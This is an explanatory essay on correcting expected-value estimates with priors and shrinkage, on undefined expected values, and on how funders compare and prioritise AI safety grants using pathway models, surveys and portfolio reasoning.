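Both results require errors to be independent of true values, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice. Ambitious research projects probably vary more in value than routine ones and are also harder to judge. A funder therefore can't use the theorems to decide how much to trust a particular estimate, but they do show that an unusually high one needs checking for blunders. A misplaced unit, a careless multiplier of 999 or an assumed mechanism that doesn't exist produces an error far out in the tail, and a second person can often find it in an afternoon.

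### Karnofsky's argument and the choice of prior

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky brought shrinkage into debates about charity with GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiply rough guesses together, note that the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and treat it as the expected value. They give well-grounded estimates no extra weight. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that he was dealing with the optimizer's curse without naming it.

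His simplest example compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. He cites a beer-rating site that adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. The same rule would give the restaurants adjusted ratings of 3.97 and 4.70.

Karnofsky then applies the idea to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. Someone who thinks the threat 99.99% likely to be empty still assigns it 0.0001 times the claimed harm, which can be as large as the stranger likes. Karnofsky instead starts from a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the value of an action. If a claim has size X and its error also has a standard deviation of X, the shrinkage formula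 gives

expected value = X/(X² + 1)

An estimate of 1 is corrected to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, the corrected estimate gets smaller as the original estimate gets larger.

This result depends on the prior. In a reply to the post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust raw estimates, but argued that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for cases like the mugging. He added that even health programmes don't quite fit a log-normal distribution, because some do harm and others have infinite cost-effectiveness, since they save as much money as they cost.

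On the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to a chart in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* that combined a prior with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 10 with an error of 1. Under those assumptions, an estimate that high would occur less than once in a trillion times, so anyone who saw one should conclude that the prior or the stated error was wrong. Mechanically averaging the prior and the estimate would hide the problem.

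*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts that a small prior probability can outweigh a favourable analysis. In its example, an invention has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports 100, the expected value rises only to 0.54.

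But the post argues that some large claims survive this correction. It estimates that about $100 million of spending had ruled out an imminent asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction. If the chance of such an impact is one in a million per century, each $10,000 saved, in expectation, one life and one ten-billionth of humanity's future. Health aid at $1,000 per life would save ten lives for the same money, so the asteroid spending would match it if that share of the future were worth only about ten lives. A prior that rejects this estimate would have to rule out large effects almost completely.

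The asteroid example is persuasive for asteroids, because the frequency of impacts comes from physical evidence, but less so for projects whose mechanism is itself a guess. The disagreement is about how quickly the probability that a claim is true falls as the claim gets bigger. Larger claims deserve less weight if a claim ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be true, but more weight if it is only half as likely.

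Another commenter, David Barry, used figures for charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, to show how much the spread matters. He assumed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of these charities span four orders of magnitude, but for $260 if they span one. He later noted that the $100 itself needed adjusting. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* supports that concern, as it reports finding major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates.

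Karnofsky doubted that people could usually write down a good prior. He preferred to rely on intuition and to look for several unrelated lines of evidence. The formula supports looking for unrelated evidence. With τ = 0.5, one estimate of 1,000 with s = 1 gives a median of 4, while four independent estimates like it give a median of 32. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the median is only 7.

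The case for intuition is weaker, because a prior that nobody writes down can hide a dislike of unfamiliar projects, and because people judge very large ratios badly. One commenter argued that intuition is often insensitive to differences of several orders of magnitude, which are the ones that matter most. Instead of relying on intuition, a funder can try several values of τ and s. If the same project ranks first throughout the plausible range, the funder doesn't have to choose one prior.

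### When the expected value is infinite or undefined

Shrinkage can't always produce a finite expected value. Silverberg and Verspagen's data on returns from patents suggested a power law with an infinite mean. If project values follow such a law, an estimate whose errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale makes the expected value finite. But if there is any chance that the estimate carries no information about a project's value, the funder's updated distribution still includes some of the original power law, and its mean is still infinite.

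If harms can be as extreme as benefits, the mean may not exist. In the *Pasadena game*, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player gains 2^n/n when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. The expected value is then 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and reordering these terms can give any total.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that real choices may have this problem. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, that total value is the sum of the values of all lives, and that the best option has the highest expected value. He imagines that humanity spreads into settlements so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and life in the settlements may be good or bad on average.

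The total value then has a distribution much like one he calls the *Aquila game*. Its tails follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5 in both directions, so the good half contributes plus infinity to the expected value and the bad half minus infinity. Anyone who gives this model a probability above zero will find that every option has an undefined expected value. They could not even use expected value theory to conclude that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good.

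Wilkinson tests possible solutions on five kinds of choice: between identical options, whether to save a life now, whether to make a good future more likely if humanity survives, whether to reduce the risk of extinction, and whether to do something that has several of these effects.

| Approach | Choices it can settle |
|---|---|
| Expected value | None |
| Weak expectation: the average over many independent repetitions | None |
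| Relative expectation: the average difference between outcomes at matching percentiles | Identical options, saving a life, a better future |
| Invariant value, in its extended form | All five |
| Expected utility that flattens extreme values | All five |

The simplest solution is to flatten or bound extreme values. A fixed upper and lower bound always gives a finite average, and for the Aquila game it is enough to take cube roots of the values, though not square roots. The drawback is that this makes the funder sensitive to risk. With a bound, an outcome twice as good as the limit counts for no more than the limit, so a funder may reject a gamble with a higher chance of doing vast good. Wilkinson notes that there are several arguments for risk neutrality, and that a funder would be adopting risk sensitivity to escape a mathematical difficulty rather than for independent reasons.

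Truncation ignores outcomes beyond a cut-off and leaves the rest unchanged. The Aquila game is symmetric, so cut-offs equally far from zero on both sides give an average of 0. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's *principal value theory* lets such cut-offs grow without limit. But for a project with only the good half of the distribution, the average keeps growing with the cut-off, becoming about 10 times larger when the cut-off is 100 times higher.

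Invariant value theory instead excludes outcomes by percentile, say the best 1% and the worst 1%, averages the rest, and then lets the excluded shares shrink toward zero. The extended form applies the same procedure to the difference between two options at each percentile. Ranking options by a single fixed percentile would be easier, but using the median, for example, would leave out the gains from any project that succeeds less than half the time.

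Invariant value theory has drawbacks too. It violates *independence*, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two is better. Cutting equally from both ends may also seem arbitrary, though Wilkinson replies that only cutting in this order always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint.

The theory also implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however small, is worth more than any finite benefit today. Wilkinson expects every faithful extension of expected value theory to imply something similar.

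This would make a comparison between two projects depend almost entirely on which one might slightly improve the far future, the effect that funders can measure least. Wilkinson calls his model very speculative and accepts that more complicated models could defeat invariant value theory too. A funder who doesn't want to base a decision on such a model can set an upper limit on value, then repeat the calculation with a limit 100 times higher. If the ranking of projects changes, it depends on the limit as well as the evidence about the projects.

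## Setting priorities among AI safety projects

How a funder asks for estimates can determine which AI safety project gets funded. Suppose a careful judge has settled views about three $1 million proposals, and the funder could otherwise buy 8 units of value with $1 million. All ranges are 90% ranges of log-normal distributions.

- The reliable project improves a tool for monitoring AI agents. It will be worth 5 to 20 units.
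- The long shot develops a theory that might make advanced AI much safer. It has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of being worth 30 to 3,000 units.
- The double-edged project makes AI systems easier to steer, which could also help companies build powerful systems sooner. It has a 70% chance of doing 10 to 100 units of good, a 20% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of doing 10 to 1,000 units of harm.

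| Form of the estimate | Reliable | Long shot | Double-edged | What the funder supports, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by typical result | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | Double-edged, reliable, long shot (with no sign of where to stop) |
| Point ratio of typical results | 1 | 0 | 2.1 | Double-edged, reliable |
| Mean of a log-normal range | 11 | 78 | 24 | Long shot, double-edged, reliable |
| Mean of a mixture | 11 | 80 | 1.6 | Long shot, reliable |
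| Mean of a joint model | 11 | 6 | −12 | Reliable |

The ranking and the point ratio both use each project's median result, so they leave out the long shot's rare success and the double-edged project's rare harm. The ratio is still more useful than the ranking because it can be compared with the projects' prices. If the double-edged project cost $3 million, the reliable one would be the better buy. A judge who was asked for the ratio of expected values, and could work it out, would have said 7 for the long shot and 0.15 for the double-edged project. A single number is therefore good enough for choosing between the projects if it is the ratio of their expected values.

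A log-normal range can't include zero, so the table assumes a lower end of 1 for the two uncertain projects, with upper ends of 300 and 88. The long shot's mean is almost right only by luck, since a lower end of 0.01 would have raised it to 235. The range can't include negative values either, so it leaves out the harm the double-edged project could do and makes that project look twice as good as the reliable one.

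The mixture solves both problems, but it models each project separately. The joint model adds two equally likely futures that affect all three projects. Dangerous AI arrives early in one, and in the other it arrives late and is less dangerous because other people have had time to solve much of the problem.

| Project | Expected value if AI arrives early | Expected value if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
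| Reliable | 14 | 8 |
| Long shot | 0% × 1,540 = 0 | 20% × 60 = 12 |
| Double-edged | 70% × 60 − 20% × 400 = −38 | 70% × 20 = 14 |

The long shot's chance of success still averages 10%, and the value of a success still averages 800. But the theory takes years to develop, so it can succeed only in the future where success is worth least. Its expected value is therefore 6 instead of 80. The mixture was wrong because the judge estimated the chance of success and its value separately.

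The best choice now depends on the probability that AI arrives early. It is the reliable project above about 22%, the long shot between 5% and 22%, and the double-edged project below 5%. The joint model's ranking also depends heavily on the zero in the long shot's row. If the theory had even a 2% chance of succeeding in the early future, the long shot's expected value would rise to 21 and it would be the best choice again. A funder should ask the applicants about that chance before refining any other estimate.

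### Pathway models

A pathway model splits a project's effect into steps and multiplies them:

reduction in risk = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × change in risk if every step happens

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* includes, for example, Sempere's estimate for the Oxford grant on the global politics of AI. The grant's recipient is now known as GovAI, and its former head had taken a senior post at DeepMind. The last two columns below are calculated from Sempere's ranges, with uncertainty measured as variance on the logarithmic scale.

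| Step | Single number | 90% range | Mean of the range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.3% | 33% |
| If so, it is built in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% | 7% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% | 90% | Under 1% |
| GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome by | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.7 points | 60% |
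| Product | 0.16% | | 0.056% | |

Sempere published 0.081% for the single numbers and 0.52% for the ranges. The first figure is half the correct product, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome. The second is about ten times too high. His code cuts each range off at 100%, which lowers the mean slightly to 0.052%, so a misplaced decimal point would exactly explain the published 0.52%.

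Simple checks would have caught both errors. The four numbers can be multiplied by hand, and the mean from the ranges can be compared with the model's own distribution. The product has a median of about 0.011% and a 90% range of roughly 0.0006% to 0.2%. A mean of 0.52% would be higher than 98% of the model's results, but the mean of a log-normal distribution this wide should be higher than about 82% of them. Sempere noticed the sixfold gap between his two answers but thought a difference of about one order of magnitude unsurprising, and people who expect estimates to be rough have less reason to look for mistakes.

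The errors did not change Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. He cites Linch Zhang's estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk. At that price, a 0.052% reduction is worth $0.5 billion to $5 billion, over a thousand times the $429,770 grant, although the grant paid for only part of the group's work. The price is very uncertain. According to *My cost effectiveness unit*, Open Philanthropy's weak lower bound for large-scale spending around 2020 was $200 trillion per world saved from a biological catastrophe, which is $20 billion per 0.01%.

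Leaving out a route to impact can distort an estimate as much as bad arithmetic. One commenter objected that the model ignores what GovAI probably does best, training people and building the field, but still thought the result was too optimistic. Adding routes raises the estimate, while dividing a route into more steps usually lowers it. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance multiply to 11%, so an analyst who divides a route finely enough can make any project look hopeless, unless they raise the later probabilities to reflect success in the earlier steps.

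### Models of field-building programmes

The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published pathway models of field-building programmes in 2023. The models estimate quality-adjusted research years rather than risk. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

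| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

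The top programme is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the bottom one. But the figure for the social event implies that one gathering added about half a research year per guest, which surprised a commenter who checked the code. The model multiplies a very slight assumed shift in the guests' research topics over many years by a large number of guests, and counts each professor as ten scientists.

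The estimates for the student programmes depend on a different assumption, that research done next year is 20% less valuable than research done now. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year today would be worth only 0.23 of a year done then, a difference of a factor of 26. The Center called its inputs first-pass guesses and said that plausible views about which topics matter could change the results by more than three orders of magnitude. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how an explicit calculation can depend on quick ratio judgements, such as how many scientists a professor is worth.

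### What funders do now

Most AI safety funding comes from a few organisations. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion in 2026, Longview Philanthropy $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the listed total, so its mistakes affect the whole field. Grant sizes also vary widely, with 2025 averages in the digest of about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 on the online platform Manifund.

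Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

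Staff time limits the funder's giving more than money does. Its 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. That is about $15,000 per working hour, so spending five hours refining an estimate delays roughly $75,000 of other grants. That amount is large relative to a small grant but trivial relative to a grant of $160 million.

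A reader of the post asked why good organisations still need more money if money is plentiful. A staff member replied that some could use extra money well, but not well enough to meet the funder's bar "on the current margin", and that others were waiting for a review or wanted other donors. So an organisation can be excellent on average even if an additional dollar would achieve little.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn, has each evaluator state a *marginal utility function* for every application, meaning how much good each further dollar would do, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. For example, an evaluator might value group X's first $200,000 at 10 units per dollar, its next $300,000 at 4, and anything more at 1, and value group Y at 6 per dollar up to $500,000. With $600,000 to spend, giving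 everything to X produces 3.3 million units, while giving X $200,000 and Y $400,000 produces 4.4 million. A single ratio of 10 to 6 would not show that, after the first $200,000, a further dollar to X does less good than a dollar to Y.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve evaluators in three tracks. Money tends to follow the evaluators who most want to fund a project, so a project can succeed without majority support. This protects a lone evaluator's judgment whether that evaluator has noticed something important or made a mistake. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the organisers added a simulated evaluator that year with the average of everyone's functions, which let them compare the choices of projects' strongest supporters with the group's.

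### Surveys of research priorities

Funders can also ask the field what matters most. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. Respondents used a scale of 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements:

- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
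- An extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

Each area's "promise" score is the product of its two average scores in the survey. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25, followed by evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and then evaluations of deception. Of the 76 areas with enough responses, a branch of the theory of how models learn scored lowest, at 4.67.

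The top area therefore scored only 4.6 times as high as the bottom one, but this ratio is almost no evidence of their relative value. The format could not have produced a ratio above 25. An expert can strongly agree with the first statement both for an area they think would prevent a disaster that kills 200 people and for one they think would prevent human extinction. The scores measure how sure people are that an area passes a threshold, but funders need to know by how much it passes.

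The order is also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 4, the area would have fallen to third. Monitoring AI agents, in fourth place, had nine ratings on each question and unusually little disagreement, so its high position is better supported.

The $10 million limit also affects the ranking. Controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for progress, and came 44th. A funder able to spend $160 million at once should not dismiss it because of its rank, since O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger programmes.

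Respondents to broader surveys rank technical research lower. *Survey of AI safety* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit on existential risk. Each could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked 10th of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked first. Some 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

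Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of AI systems seizing power, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. A commenter argued that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them a reading list that promoted the winning cause. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos featured most prominently. The commenter also pointed out that some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one, in which case "more" meant different things to them.

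In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers directly for ratios of value, using one additional graduate of a training programme for alignment researchers as the unit, and kept answers from 50 readers with relevant experience. The median respondent valued one graduate as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. Moving US AI policy from a median outcome to one at the 55th percentile was valued at $8.1 million, or 65 graduates.

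One commenter found that absurdly low for a government with a $6 trillion budget. Another replied that "5%" was so poorly defined that any clarification would change the answer wildly. A third thought that people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could differ in impact by more than four orders of magnitude. The unit, a graduate, had a similar problem, because a graduate added by extra funding may be worse than the average one. These ratios are closer to what a funder needs than scores from 1 to 5, but the medians came from a wide range of answers, and the blogger advised using them only as a very rough starting point.

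In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of the 24 risks they considered more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with practical precautions. A perfect ranking of risks would still not be enough to rank projects, because there may be nothing useful to fund for a large risk, while a smaller one may have a cheap solution.

### A few large bets or many small ones

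If each project's value grows with the logarithm of its funding, the best split funds each project in proportion to its relative value. With two projects, one worth 3 times as much as the other gets 75% of the money, and one worth 3,000 times as much gets all but $333 of each $1 million. If value grows with the square root of funding, returns diminish more slowly, and the project worth 3 times as much gets 90%.

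These shares should depend on expected values, which vary less than outcomes do. With forecasts as weak as the venture capital firm's, expected values might span a factor of only 2.5. Under logarithmic returns, a funder dividing money between a project at the top of that range and one at the bottom should give 71% to the first and 29% to the second. If expected values span a factor of 100, the split is 99 to 1. A funder that wants to concentrate on probable outliers therefore needs some evidence that it can recognise them.

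Average cost-effectiveness can make concentrating funding look better than it is. The Center for AI Safety estimated that a $35,000 version of its workshop would gain 250 research years, compared with 360 for the full $110,000 version. The last $75,000 would therefore buy 110 research years, or about 1,500 per $1 million, compared with 7,000 per $1 million for the first $35,000. Returns can also rise at first. A new laboratory may achieve nothing until it can afford a team and enough computing power, so half the money may buy much less than half the result.

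Spreading money across projects helps less when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose a funder backs ten long shots, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Now suppose all ten can succeed only if AI arrives late, which has a 50% chance, and each has a 20% chance if it does. The chance of at least one success falls to 45%, and even backing a hundred such projects would not raise it above 50%. If five instead need AI to arrive early, with the same odds, the chance is 67%.

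The expected number of successes is one in every case, so a funder who values each success equally has no reason to prefer one case over another. The choice matters a great deal, however, when the projects are rival solutions to one problem and a single success would be enough. The number of grants or research fields is then a poor measure of diversity, because ten projects in ten fields may all assume that AI companies will cooperate with outside researchers.

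Coefficient Giving combines both strategies. In a newsletter, its staff member Jeremy Klemin lists three concepts as essential to its grantmaking: strategic cause selection; hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for a few very large successes; and worldview diversification, which divides money among different views of what matters. One of its teams plans for AI transforming the world within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates for that change.

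A small trial can be better than either funding or rejecting a long shot. In the three-project example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory could be developed quickly, which would give it a 20% chance of success in the early future too. Its expected value would then be 160. Otherwise it remains 6, so the average is about 21. If a $100,000 pilot could show whether quick development is possible, the funder could back the long shot if it is and the reliable project if it isn't. That plan is worth 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 11 = 26, about 4.5 units more than funding the long shot without a pilot. This gain is well above the 0.8 units that $100,000 could buy elsewhere.

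Real pilots give less certain answers and take time. Coefficient Giving thinks money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. If advanced AI may arrive soon, a one-year pilot could use up much of the time when the project would have been useful. Pilots are most valuable when they are quick and a bad result would actually stop the funding.

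Some research may also speed up the development of AI. One of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents worried about this in the top-ranked area, because learning to forecast new abilities may help companies produce them. Suppose a project directly cuts existential risk by 0.02 percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by a week. If an extra year of preparation would cut the risk by 2 points, losing a week raises it by 0.038 points, so the project does net harm. If companies would have made the same discovery anyway, the project doesn't bring dangerous AI forward and still cuts the risk by 0.02 points.

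Both of those inputs are guesses, but a ratio question that assumes positive values wouldn't elicit them. Spreading money across several such projects doesn't protect a funder either, because each could speed up AI development a little. A funder can reduce the problem by paying for uses of the research that help safety more than development, or by sharing the results only with people who need them, though restricting results makes it harder for others to find mistakes.

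### Quick ratios or explicit models

Sempere recommended quick ratios for small decisions and explicit models for major ones, because critics can see a model's assumptions and challenge them one at a time. He had also become more convinced that people could estimate reductions in existential risk directly, though at some expense.

The advice suits the size of the grants. At the trial's rate of 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, and $100 an hour, quick ratios cost $260 to $490, or 1% to 2% of an average Manifund grant. A detailed model could easily cost more than it saved. For grants of tens of millions of dollars, weeks of modelling would be worth paying for even with a small chance of changing the decision.

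One argument against relying on explicit models is that showing the steps did not prevent a tenfold error in Sempere's own example. The most influential step in that model, the 5-point improvement, was also a quick judgement based mainly on one person's job. Judges may find such a number harder to estimate than the ratio between two familiar grants. Explicit models may also favour projects whose path to impact is easy to describe. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* notes that GovAI had published an unusually clear account of how its work was supposed to help, and that writing one for a small grant might take too long. Analysts often can't identify the eventual users of basic research, so they may leave its most important route to impact out of the model.

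Quick, direct ratio estimates are also useful for checking a model in important decisions, because the two methods share fewer assumptions than two versions of the same model would. If a model implies that one grant is worth 200 times another and experienced judges say 3, the funder should find out which step accounts for the difference before funding either. For a $160 million grant, two people could each spend 100 hours on a separate model and then compare the results with direct ratio estimates. If each hour of work delays $15,000 of other grants, this would delay about $3 million, or 2% of the grant being evaluated.
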